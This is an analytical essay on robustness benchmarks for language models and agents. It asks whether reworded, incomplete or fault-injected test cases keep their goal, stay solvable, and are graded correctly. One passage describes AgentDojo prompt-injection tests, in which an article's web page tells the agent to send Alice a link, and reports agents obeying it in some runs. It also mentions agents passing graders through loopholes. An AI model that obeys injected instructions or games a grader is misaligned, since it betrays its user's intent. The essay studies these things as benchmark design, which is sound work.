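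In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Texts altered by two leading attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' proposed pass mark of 4 ("agree"). One altered film review replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". Across both attacks, 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors.

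Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on how much a substitute could differ from the original until readers rated the results at about 4. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of the lost successes were valid, because the limits are embedding thresholds, which also reject fair tests. But most of the vulnerability originally reported depended on the looser limits. Those limits had also distorted a comparison with GeneticAttack. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher, but with the same limits on both, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often.

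In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, and had people label the results. For only about 10% of the generated examples did at least four out of five annotators choose the original label. The rest had changed meaning or misled the annotators too. Models still did badly after the benchmark was filtered using these labels. The average score of ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, fell from 93.16 on GLUE to 41.69. The models were brittle, but the benchmark is made up of examples that had already fooled several models, so it measures something close to their worst-case performance.

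Part of the problem was how the attacks found synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used methods produced many substitutes that were ungrammatical or changed the sentence's meaning. Methods that relied on WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, ignored which sense of a word the sentence used. In a flight request, such a method might replace "book" with "volume".

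Attacks favour invalid cases because they keep an altered sentence only if the classifier's answer changes. If a word swap reverses the sentiment of a review, a good classifier will change its answer, and the attack will count that as a success. *Double Perturbation* (2021) includes a small measurement of this effect. Annotators judged that 85% of ordinary examples kept their sentiment after a synonym swap, compared with 71% of examples that a search had selected because the swap changed the model's answer.

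The makers of the agent tests described below don't select rewrites by whether the agent fails them, and they often use language models, which paraphrase much better than a word list. The 90% figure therefore shouldn't be carried over to these tests, but it is a good reason to measure the rate again. The older studies show how to do this, which is to give people a sample of rewrites and ask whether the meaning has survived, not how similar the two texts look.

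### What rephrasing costs an agent

Gupta's edits moderately lowered success rates. An agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and in 88.1% with the medium edits. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

The benchmark contains only 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, because Gupta tried two agent designs with two settings for tool faults and ran each combination twice. If rewording removed a constraint from just two tasks, that could explain all 14 extra failures. Gupta does not report checking whether the edited requests met his own criterion of leading to the same final state. It is also unclear which kind of edit caused the extra failures, because the medium setting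 combines paraphrases with corrections, distractors and everything in the light setting.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and got different results on their two benchmarks. They had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times and told it to preserve all the original information. They then removed leftover formatting and discarded any rewrite shorter than ten characters. Their protocol has no step that compares a rewrite's meaning with the original's, so the chatty booking request and the Paris question could both pass.

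Most leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench's airline tasks, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has few valid sequences of actions to choose from, so a slight misreading rarely takes it far off course. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on its mistake.

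Faulty rewrites would produce the same pattern. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can often clear up a vague request. In GAIA, it gets one question and must give one exact answer, so a dropped word such as "most" can lead it to a wrong answer. The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations, but a person could by reading the GAIA rewrites that many models failed.

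The wide differences between models in sensitivity to rephrasing are better evidence of real brittleness, because faulty rewrites alone would not explain them. All 15 models were tested on the same stored rewrites, and each model's score is the ratio of its perturbed to its clean success rate. If a tenth of the rewrites were impossible and otherwise typical, every model's ratio would be a tenth lower. Models may also differ in how well they guess what a vague question meant, but a robustness test should arguably measure that skill.

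### Brittleness or drift in meaning?

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared different kinds of edit. They tested ten models on school arithmetic, competition mathematics, and questions that combine facts from several documents. Each model worked in two formats, one in which it wrote out its reasoning and one in which it alternated reasoning with actions. Eight further configurations varied which model wrote the paraphrases, bringing the total to 68 combinations, which they call cells.

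They edited every question in five ways. Two of the edits, paraphrase and synonym substitution, change the words that carry the content. The other three, which Zhang and Guo call presentation changes, reorder sentences, alter the layout or insert an irrelevant sentence. For each edit they calculated an inconsistency rate:

IR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ(edited) ≠ aᵢ(original)].

Here N is the number of questions, aᵢ is the agent's answer to question i, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ. The gap in a cell is the average rate for the two content edits minus the average rate for the three presentation edits. The gap averaged 19.7 percentage points across the 68 cells and was positive in 64 of them.

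This difference is in how often answers changed, not in accuracy, because a paraphrase that turned a wrong answer into a right one also counts as an inconsistency. Run-to-run randomness produces inconsistencies too, but it affects both kinds of edit and should mostly cancel out in the difference.

The gap does not arise simply because paraphrases change more text. Zhang and Guo compared edits of similar size within each cell, and the gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points. They measured size by characters changed, words shared, distance between embeddings, and change in length. But matching edits by size does little to show whether they preserve meaning, since replacing "cheapest" with "cheap" is a small edit on all four measures.

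Their protection against changes of meaning was weaker. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, wrote the paraphrases and synonym versions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted a version if it judged that the correct answer was unchanged, and no person checked the results. Fixed rules produced the presentation changes, and a program then confirmed that the numbers, units and question words were still there. Meaning could therefore change fairly easily in the paraphrases and synonym versions but hardly at all in the presentation changes, and that difference alone would create a gap in the direction that Zhang and Guo found.

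Their own supplementary checks show how much the gap depends on the set-up:

- Without the Qwen models, the average gap is 11.1 points over 48 cells. This implies an average of about 40 points in the other 20, where a Qwen model was answering questions that another Qwen model had usually rewritten.
- A different model re-judged 1,486 of the decisions that the Qwen judge had made. The two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Going by the new judge's decisions, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells, little more than half.
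- On an eleventh model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, Zhang and Guo predicted a clear gap in four cells and found an average of 1.1 points.

The last result fits neither explanation well, because this capable model should have changed its answers if the paraphrases had often changed the question or if models in general were brittle to paraphrase. The safest conclusion is that the gap exists for the models in the main panel, seven of which have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and that its size depends heavily on which models write and judge the rewrites.

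Zhang and Guo recorded every run, so they could use the existing data to look for signs that a paraphrase changed the question. If it did, capable models should tend to switch to the same new answer, because it is the right answer to the new question. If the models are merely brittle, their new answers should scatter. The result would still apply only to questions with short answers, where the agent has no database to change and no customer to consult.

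### Acceptance gates

Test builders can also try to filter out bad rewrites before testing any model on them. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to edit 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways at five levels of severity, then put every candidate through a series of checks. Of the 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed.

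The checks depend on the type of edit. For a paraphrase, a structural check confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still present. A language model then decides whether the new text entails the original, meaning that everything in the original follows from it. Finally, another model judges whether the problem and its answer are unchanged. For an inserted sentence, the last check is instead whether the sentence is irrelevant. Layout changes skip the entailment check because they leave every word in place.

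Checking entailment in this direction is good at catching lost constraints. "Fly on 5 March" does not entail "fly on the morning of 5 March", so the gate should reject a paraphrase that drops the morning. The check misses added constraints, because "fly on the morning of 5 March in an aisle seat" entails the original request but asks for more. Checking entailment in both directions would catch both errors in a paraphrase, but it would also reject every harmless distractor, so inserted sentences need a separate check for relevance.

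Golsefid also measures how severe each edit turned out to be. For most of the families, severity is the share of the text that changed:

severity = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two texts. If the original and the rewrite have 100 characters each and 60 of them match, the severity is 1 − 120/200 = 0.4. A candidate that the generator produced as a level 3 edit but that measures as level 2 goes into the results as level 2. Without this step, a generator that returned timid paraphrases when asked for drastic ones would make a model look robust to drastic paraphrasing. The character count only ranks edits that have already passed a separate check of meaning.

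With these checks in place, paraphrasing did little harm. Golsefid weights accuracy by severity, so that larger edits count for more. On this measure, the four models scored between 1.5 and 3.8 points lower on paraphrases than on the unedited problems. Three of them scored 2 to 5 points lower on paraphrases than on layout changes, while GPT-4o mini lost 8 points on layout changes and less than 3 on paraphrases. These gaps between paraphrases and layout changes are much smaller than the one Zhang and Guo report, and one has the opposite sign. Golsefid's models and measure are different, so this doesn't prove that looser checking inflated Zhang and Guo's gap, but it is what one would expect if it had.

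Golsefid did not validate the gates against human judgement, and recommends doing so. The gates also reject candidates for reasons other than changed meaning, such as adding too little text, so the 21% failure rate does not measure how often rewriting changes the meaning. If the language models that act as gates tend to reject paraphrases that stray far from the original wording, the remaining requests will be less varied than those of real users.

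### Requests with a fact missing

Unlike a reworded request, an incomplete one requires the agent to notice the gap and then fill it or report it.

Golsefid puts unanswerable problems in a separate family, where the correct response is to refuse or point out the difficulty. The four models did this for 92–95% of the problems that lacked an essential quantity. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four did so only 7–8% of the time and otherwise usually computed an answer. Golsefid's overall curve still combines this family with the others. The curve drops steeply at the highest severity level, mostly because of the impossible premises, but a reader who saw only the curve might attribute the drop to heavy rewording.

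In *AgentPerturb*, by contrast, Xu and colleagues keep the original goal and answer, since their simulated user can supply the missing fact. The perturbations involve missing, redundant or incorrect information. Each of these three kinds can affect the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation or the tool descriptions, which gives 12 families of perturbation. A language model vets each case before it enters the test.

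They ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers long jobs across several software applications. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. The loss varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost 2.5% of its clean score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

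One of their APEX-Agents cases shows a fair omission. The agent has to work out how much enterprise value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earns $466 million. Once the target belongs to the buyer, the market is assumed to value its earnings at the buyer's multiple, so the gain is

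(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

Xu and colleagues deleted the figure 17.1 from a plan that the agent had inherited from an earlier conversation. The agent then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, which is the target's price rather than the value the deal creates. It could have avoided this error by asking the user or by checking the slide deck among its files, where 17.1 still appears twice. The request also included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which the agent dismissed as irrelevant. It is fair to blame the agent, because the goal hadn't changed, the task could still be solved, and there was a visible sign that something was missing.

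On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any of the other 11 families of perturbations. This finding needs more caution because it rests on only the five models for which Xu and colleagues had complete data, and each had solved just three to eight of the 25 clean tasks in a single attempt.

Some omissions are also harder to notice than others. The generator's instructions for this family suggest dropping an essential fact, a working directory, a hint about which tools to use, or the required format of the answer. The gap is obvious when a request to move a flight has no new date. But a request for a report still looks complete without the format, so a sensible agent will choose one and deliver the report. The simulated user would have supplied the format, but the agent had no reason to ask. An agent may also reasonably make its best guess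 if it believes it is working unattended and doesn't expect an answer.

Xu and colleagues found that agents rarely notice trouble. They read 30 runs, covering all kinds of damage, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed case after passing the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. Only one agent stated a problem outright, and it gave up without asking the user. Golsefid's models, by contrast, flagged 92–95% of incomplete mathematics problems. A short problem with a number missing cannot be solved, whereas an agent with a folder of documents can nearly always find some number to use. To tell whether agents are overlooking a visible gap or the gap is invisible, a builder could give the shortened requests to a few people and count how many ask for the missing fact.

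## Showing that the changed task can still be solved

Careful reading often shows whether a reworded request has the same goal, but it rarely shows whether anyone can still reach that goal. The feasibility condition in a task contract requires at least one accepted plan that works in the changed environment. A builder can show that a case meets this condition by producing one such plan. Showing that a case fails it requires ruling out every plan, which is usually much harder.

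Test builders rely on five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that this kind of edit is harmless | Most cases of this kind are probably solvable | The edit needs a closer look |
| A model's opinion of the case | The case is probably solvable, if the model is accurate | The case may be impossible, if the model is accurate |
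| A run by an agent or a person | Somebody can pass the case under the conditions of that run | Very little |
| Replay of the reference solution | The saved actions still work | The saved actions no longer work |
| Exhaustive search of a finite model | A plan exists in the model | No plan exists in the model |

### Rules, opinions and test runs

A typical rule is that adding an unrelated booking to an airline's database cannot stop an agent from changing a customer's flight. The rule is usually right, but the extra booking might take the last seat, and nobody has checked the individual case. Rules are safest when the edit can't affect anything that a solution uses.

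A language model that reads each case might detect the missing seat. Xu and colleagues, for example, have a model judge whether at least one path still leads to the expected result. The model doesn't attempt the task, so a builder has to measure its accuracy separately. One way is to take tasks known to be solvable, disable every route in half of them, and count how often the model classifies a task correctly.

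A passing run is better evidence, because somebody has completed the task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, a language model changes a task's environment so that the usual solution stops working, and writes an adapted solution. The researchers keep the changed task only if the adapted solution passes the grader, the original reference solution fails, and an agent passes in at least one of several fresh runs.

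A fresh run that passes shows that an agent can discover the change and deal with it. The adapted solution can't show this, because the model that wrote it knew what had changed, while the agents under test get instructions that don't mention the change.

A failed run is weak evidence that a case can't be solved, since the agent may not be good enough. Suppose an agent solves a valid case in one run out of five on average. Five independent runs will all fail 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a builder who requires one success will often discard the case. With 20 runs, the chance that all of them fail is about 1%. This filter mostly removes hard cases, so the remaining ones will be easier than the full set of valid cases and will suit agents similar to the one used for filtering.

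A person can also do the test run. The evidence is strongest if the person has the same tools and information as the agent, since someone who can phone the airline might solve a task that the agent can't.

An agent can pass the grader without doing the task if it finds a loophole. *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, confirmed that an agent that does nothing scores 0. It also ran 46,662 test episodes with random, directed, optimized and periodic movements, looking for any motion that would break the simulator or earn an undeserved pass.

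### Replaying the reference solution

Replay follows a route the benchmark's makers know to be legitimate, and it takes almost no effort to repeat. In *RoboARC*, every puzzle comes with a reference solution that earns full marks under the same grading that agents face. *RoboARC* also adjusts the simulator so that the same actions end in the same state on different processors. In a less predictable environment, a replay could fail by chance.

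Shahriyar and colleagues tested, without running an agent, how well replay identifies valid cases. They used the same 16 office tasks as in their comparison of three specifications. Each task is a small finite model that either a primary or a backup route can complete. They made six versions of each task, 96 cases in total, and replayed the saved solution, which uses the primary route. They then applied the four checks of the task contract, using exhaustive search to decide feasibility.

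| Version of the task | Cases | Replay succeeds | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Primary route disabled | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Primary route renamed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient accepted | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Replaying a saved plan gave the wrong answer in 48 of the 96 cases. In 32 of those 48, the case was valid but replay failed because the primary route had a new name or no longer worked, even though the backup still led to the original outcome. For example, a saved plan that downloads a report and emails it will fail if downloads are disabled, although an agent could still share a link to the report.

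Replay also succeeded in 16 invalid cases in which the changed task would accept an additional recipient. The saved solution passed because it still reached the original outcome, but an agent that involved the extra recipient would pass too. Such a case no longer tests whether the agent keeps to the authorized recipient.

A builder who used replay as the only filter would therefore keep 48 cases, a third of them invalid, and throw away 32 valid ones. These proportions don't estimate how often replay goes wrong in real benchmarks. Every row of the table is all or nothing, so the experiment amounts to six situations repeated over 16 similar tasks, and Shahriyar and colleagues chose the situations. It does show how each error arises. They summarize the two limits as follows, where ⇏ means "does not imply", F is feasibility and ¬ means "not":

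replay fails ⇏ ¬F(z, z′)

replay succeeds ⇏ SameTask(z, z′).

A successful replay shows that the task can be solved, but only if the evaluator still accepts the saved plan and the result satisfies the original goal, not an edited one. For example, if an edit to the airline's policy forbids agents to rebook flights directly, a replay that does so may still reach the right state, but it no longer demonstrates an acceptable solution.

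Another limit of replay is that it shows the necessary actions are possible, but not that an agent can find out what they are. This matters when a request is missing a fact. The saved solution to the flight task, for example, contains a rebooking call with "5 March" already filled in. If an edit deletes the date from both the passenger's message and the simulated passenger's script, the replay still succeeds, although no agent could work out which day to choose.

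The same caution applies to *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code. It has reference solutions for all 25 tasks, written with privileged information about each scene but run through the same interface that agents use. Their success shows that the interface is adequate for the tasks, but not that an agent can get enough information from its own observations.

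A builder can avoid some of these errors. A program that renames a tool can also rename it in the saved calls, and a second saved solution can cover the backup route. A solution written as a short program that looks up the date instead of storing it would fail when the date is missing. If replay still fails, it is sensible to label the case "unresolved", as Shahriyar and colleagues do in their AgentDojo study. Rejecting the case requires another kind of evidence.

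### Searching every possibility

Only a complete search can prove that a task is impossible. The searcher lists every state the task can be in and every permitted move, then marks the states that can be reached from the initial state in one move, then in two, and so on until no new ones appear. If the goal is still unmarked, the task has no solution.

Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018) contains an example in which four missionaries and four cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A state records who is on each bank and where the boat is, and only 26 states obey the rule. Crossings connect 22 of these states into two separate groups of 11, and the other four are isolated. The starting state is in one group and the goal is in the other, so the eight people cannot all get across.

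The method has two main weaknesses. The number of states grows quickly, so a search can't list every state of an airline's database. The proof also applies only to the model that was searched, as Shahriyar and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the model includes the airline's rebooking tool but not its tools for cancelling and making reservations, the search will appear to prove that a broken rebooking tool makes the request impossible, even if the real agent could cancel the reservation and make a new one.

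### The River Crossing dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed about a set of tests that included impossible puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three actor–agent pairs, and three people in larger puzzles. The models' accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted as a collapse in reasoning.

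Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across the river. The tests included puzzles of that size and counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen cited Efimova's proof that the corresponding missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle has no solution.

The result also applies to actors and agents, with the agents as missionaries and the actors as cannibals. Wherever there is an agent, the rule requires every actor present to have their own agent there, so actors never outnumber agents. Any solution to the actors' puzzle would therefore also solve the missionaries' puzzle, which has no solution for six pairs with a three-person boat.

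The limit was already well known. *LLM+AL* (2025) reproduces McCarthy's 1998 list of puzzle variations, which includes the remark that a boat for three can take five missionaries and five cannibals across, but not six of each. Before testing, later researchers checked that their puzzles could be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the experiment with only solvable puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) included a boat for four, which was large enough for every puzzle size it tested.

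In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that those sizes need a larger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They kept their conclusion because most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

That defence is reasonable for the models they tested, because impossible cases lower a model's score in proportion to its success on the solvable ones, and these models solved almost nothing beyond the smallest puzzles. The original test would have been much more misleading for a better model. A model that could solve every five-pair puzzle would still have seemed to collapse at six pairs, however well it reasoned. Lawsen also asserts that models received zero for recognizing that the puzzles were unsolvable,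 but the comment gives no example of a model doing so.

### Looking for the most damaging noise

A solvability check comes under more strain when researchers search deliberately for difficult cases. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues use a language model, the generator, to add noise to tasks, and they look for the instructions to the generator that do the most harm. They write the search as

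θ* = arg max over θ of L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1.

Here x is the original task, θ is the generator's system prompt, and G(x; θ) is the noisy task. L measures how much the noise lowers the performance of a fixed reference agent A, for which they suggest a strong model such as OpenAI's o3. S is 1 if the noisy task can be solved and 0 if not. They keep adjusting θ to increase L, then freeze the best prompt and use it to generate noise for all the agents in the benchmark.

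Wang and colleagues describe this constraint as strict, but they don't explain how they computed S, and their appendices give no procedure for deciding whether a noisy task is solvable. They may have applied a rule, asked a model or done test runs, and these methods deserve very different degrees of trust.

The omission matters because the search favors prompts that make tasks impossible if the check misses them. Suppose the reference agent passes 70% of the clean tasks, and one prompt produces fair noise that lowers this to 55%. Another prompt produces the same noise but also makes a tenth of the tasks impossible, which lowers the pass rate to 49.5%. The search will choose the second prompt unless the check catches the impossible tasks. Synonym attacks on text classifiers had the same problem, since they selected altered sentences by whether the classifier's answer changed.

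In the published samples of tool noise, a passenger asks how many suitcases they can bring, and the clean reservation record lists one bag. The truncated, misleading and redundant outputs still include that figure, so the agent can find it. The erroneous output gives three bags and the wrong cabin class, and the execution failure returns only an error message. Whether the task can be solved in these last two cases depends on what happens when the agent calls the tool again or looks elsewhere, which the samples don't show.

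Execution failures were the most damaging kind of tool noise in Wang and colleagues' tests, lowering the average score to 0.31. Wang and colleagues write that these failures "sever the agent's access to environmental feedback", and that agents cannot infer the state of the environment by reasoning alone. If access is severed for the whole run, a task that depends on the tool is impossible and should have failed the solvability check. If a retry restores access, the task is solvable, and the agent's failure to recover is a real weakness. The error message in their sample is an HTTP 503, which websites commonly use for temporary unavailability, so it is plausible that a retry would restore access, but the paper does not confirm this.

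If the grader is correct, an agent's success rate is a lower bound on the share of cases that can be solved. With execution failures, o3 had the best score on the retail tasks, 48.0%, compared with 80.0% on the clean versions. GPT-5.2 had the best score on the delivery tasks, 28.7%, compared with 62.1% on the clean versions. So at least 48.0% of the retail tasks and 28.7% of the delivery tasks could still be solved with execution failures, but we can't tell from the scores alone how many of the others could be.

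Wang and colleagues probably have the data to check whether their noisy tasks can still be solved. They ran 24 models four times on each task, for 96 runs per task. If all the models faced the same noise, one pass would show that the noisy task was solvable. They could then report how many tasks no model passed and examine those by hand.

### Faults that a retry cannot fix

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta labels faults by whether a retry can succeed. Timeouts, dropped connections and temporary rate limits count as recoverable. Only some faults in the returned data are recoverable.

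This label alone doesn't establish whether the task can be solved. A retry can't lift an account suspension, but the agent may have another way to finish the task. Conversely, a retry can overcome a timeout, but the agent may run out of time first. If a search returns an outdated cached price, repeating it may not help, but a different tool might show the current price.

Gupta's method of injecting faults further complicates the "recoverable" or "unrecoverable" label. In the published algorithm, the program decides at random whether to inject a fault each time the agent calls a tool. For a recoverable fault, it returns an error message without running the tool, while for an unrecoverable fault, it runs the tool and alters the response. A booking call with an "unrecoverable" fault would therefore still make the booking, and the grader, which inspects the final state, could pass the run. The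 algorithm also does not keep track of earlier faults, so an agent that repeats a call has a good chance of getting a normal response, whichever label the first fault had.

The faults in Gupta's experiments therefore probably made few tasks impossible. The experiments used a medium setting, in which 17.5% of tool calls have a fault. Half of the faults are timeouts and temporary rate limits, a fifth are partial responses, and the rest are changed data formats and stale data, with no account suspensions.

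Gupta also defined a heavier setting, which the reported experiments don't use. In that setting, faults affect 27.5% of calls, and 15% of those faults are account suspensions, so about 4% of calls trigger one. If a suspension lasted for the rest of the run and blocked every route, a task with five calls would become impossible about 19% of the time. If a benchmark included those runs, its success rate would reflect the fault settings as well as the agent.

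Recoverable faults give clearer evidence about agents. Gupta compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures. The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). These figures appear to cover only explicit errors, not altered data. Gupta also observed that agents sometimes abandoned a task after a rate limit when they could have retried. It is fair to count that against them if they had enough steps left.

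### Solvable within the limits

Benchmarks usually limit the number of steps, the time or the length of an answer, so a task can have a solution that no longer fits. Suppose a task needs n successful tool calls, the harness allows L calls, and each call fails independently with probability f. An agent that makes no mistakes and always retries will finish only if at least n of its L calls succeed, which has probability

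P = Σ from j = n to L of C(L, j) (1 − f)ʲ fᴸ⁻ʲ,

where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose which j calls succeed. If the task needs 8 calls, the limit is 10 and a fifth of calls fail, P is 68%. Even a perfect agent would fail almost a third of the time. With a limit of 15 calls, it would fail less than 1% of the time.

Real agents use more calls than this. In Gupta's experiments, each fault added an average of 1.2 calls for the ReAct agents and 1.8 for the Reflexion agents. A builder could estimate the effect of a limit by giving the reference solution a simple retry rule, running it many times under the same faults, and publishing its success rate next to the agents' scores.

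Delays use up time in the same way. If a perturbation makes every tool call take a minute and the run has a ten-minute limit, a task that needs twelve consecutive calls is impossible, even though each call works. A replay without the time limit would not reveal this. Even with the limit, a replay could finish in time when an agent would not, because replaying saved actions leaves out the time the model takes to think.

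The reference solutions in *CodeActionBench* had to meet the same kinds of limits as the agents. All 25 stayed within their budgets for tool calls and simulated time. *CodeActionBench* reports how many calls and how much time each one used, so readers can see how much of the budget was left. An agent will usually need some of what was left, because it has to find out for itself what the reference solutions got from privileged information.

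Another dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* concerned answer length. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. At that rate, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens (4,095 moves) and thirteen take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models 64,000 tokens, which is enough for twelve disks but not thirteen.

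Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. They pointed out that the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the failures started well before the limit but suggests that models chose to stop early, and quotes one that explicitly cut its list short. Stopping early may explain some unfinished answers, but it does not explain wrong moves.

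Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens across a small number of trials. This version fits well within the limit, but it is a different task, because writing a short, well-known algorithm takes a different skill from listing 32,767 moves without a mistake.

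## Keeping the automatic grader correct

A perturbed case can keep its goal and be solvable within every limit, yet still get a wrong mark. Builders usually write the grader for the clean case, and a change to the data can make the grader wrong without causing any visible error.

### What a state-based grader compares

A state-based grader checks what the agent leaves behind, such as database rows, files or sent messages. Some compare the whole final state with an expected one. Others test a list of conditions, for example that Ana's reservation is on the morning flight of 5 March and that nobody else's reservation has changed.

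Suppose s₀ is the starting state and π is the reference solution. In a whole-state comparison, the agent passes when

final state = Exec(s₀, π),

where Exec(s₀, π) is the state that results from running π on s₀. A perturbation δ replaces the starting state with δ(s₀), so a correct run on the perturbed case ends in

Exec(δ(s₀), π′),

where π′ is the reference solution with any corrections that the change makes necessary. A builder who updates the starting state but not the solution will get the right expected state after a harmless change and the wrong one after a change that affects the solution.

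A list of conditions needs less updating because it doesn't cover most of the database. But each condition refers to particular rows, values or counts, and a perturbation can change any of them.

### How perturbations break the comparison

Suppose an edit changes the format of reservation numbers, so that Ana's reservation R1 becomes BD-0001. A grader that still looks up R1 finds nothing. If it treats a missing row as a failure, it fails every agent. But if it checks a negative condition, such as "R1 is no longer on the 3 March flight", even an agent that does nothing satisfies the condition, because R1 doesn't exist.

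Sometimes the perturbation changes the state that the grader compares. An extra booking changes a fingerprint of the whole database, as in the earlier flight example, and a change during the run can cause a similar error. Suppose the grader requires every row except Ana's to match the starting state, and the test moves another passenger's flight halfway through. The grader will then fail the agent for an edit that the test made.

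An agent that cancels Ana's reservation and books a new one leaves a cancelled row and a new reservation number. If the evaluator accepts that route, the conditions should require that Ana has one active reservation and that it is on the right flight, instead of describing row R1. The comparison should also skip fields that can differ harmlessly, such as the time of booking.

The correct answer can also move. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, ask an agent to approve an insurance claim and change the policy's limit while it works. The right amount is

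approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

If the limit on a hypothetical $900 claim with a $100 deductible falls from $750 to $600, so does the correct amount. A grader that stored $750 as the answer would pass an agent that used the old limit and fail one that noticed the change. The *EnvOS* grader instead uses the limit in force when the agent approves the claim.

Other recent benchmarks also need graders that can handle a correct answer that changes during a run. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, sends emails and chat messages during a run that can add constraints and force the agent to revise earlier decisions. STT-Arena, a 2026 benchmark of tool use, triggers events that can invalidate the agent's plan and then applies rules to the final state, according to Kadu and colleagues. Replaying saved actions, as τ-bench's successor does, can adjust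 for extra rows but not for a changed answer, because the saved actions contain the old values.

### AgentDojo's inbox check

In one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the user asks the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted in a channel and send the summary to Alice. The grader counts the messages in Alice's inbox before and after the run and requires exactly one more. Bhagwatkar and colleagues object that an agent that sends Alice the summary and another message fails, even though it did the task.

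The perturbation makes this error more likely. In the paper's example, the article's web page contains a hostile instruction to send Alice a link. If the agent obeys and also sends the summary, the inbox grows by two messages. AgentDojo already checks separately whether the attack succeeded, so the extra message counts against the agent twice. A defence that only stopped the agent from sending the link would also appear to make it better at sending summaries.

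Agents sometimes meet both the user's goal and the attacker's. When Shahriyar and colleagues ran four models on 36 AgentDojo tasks, this happened in 186 of 2,592 attacked runs. A grader that reports the two results separately shows these cases, whereas the strict count does not.

The strict count is useful because someone who asks for one summary doesn't want five copies. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues replaced such counts with checks on content and moved hostile text that had overwritten task data, the measured success rate under attack rose. But a content check alone would pass an agent that sent five copies. A builder who cares about unwanted messages can test for them in a separate condition, so that readers can tell a missing summary from an extra one.

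### Grading the tool calls instead

Some graders compare the agent's tool calls with an expected list. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes 199 short tasks from five benchmarks, each with a unique correct call, and checks the agent's output with fixed rules. This kind of grader needs no database and no language model as a judge. It can also score how an agent responds to an injected error. The harness answers the agent's first call with an error message and scores the next turn, giving full credit for a retry with the correct tool and none for giving up.

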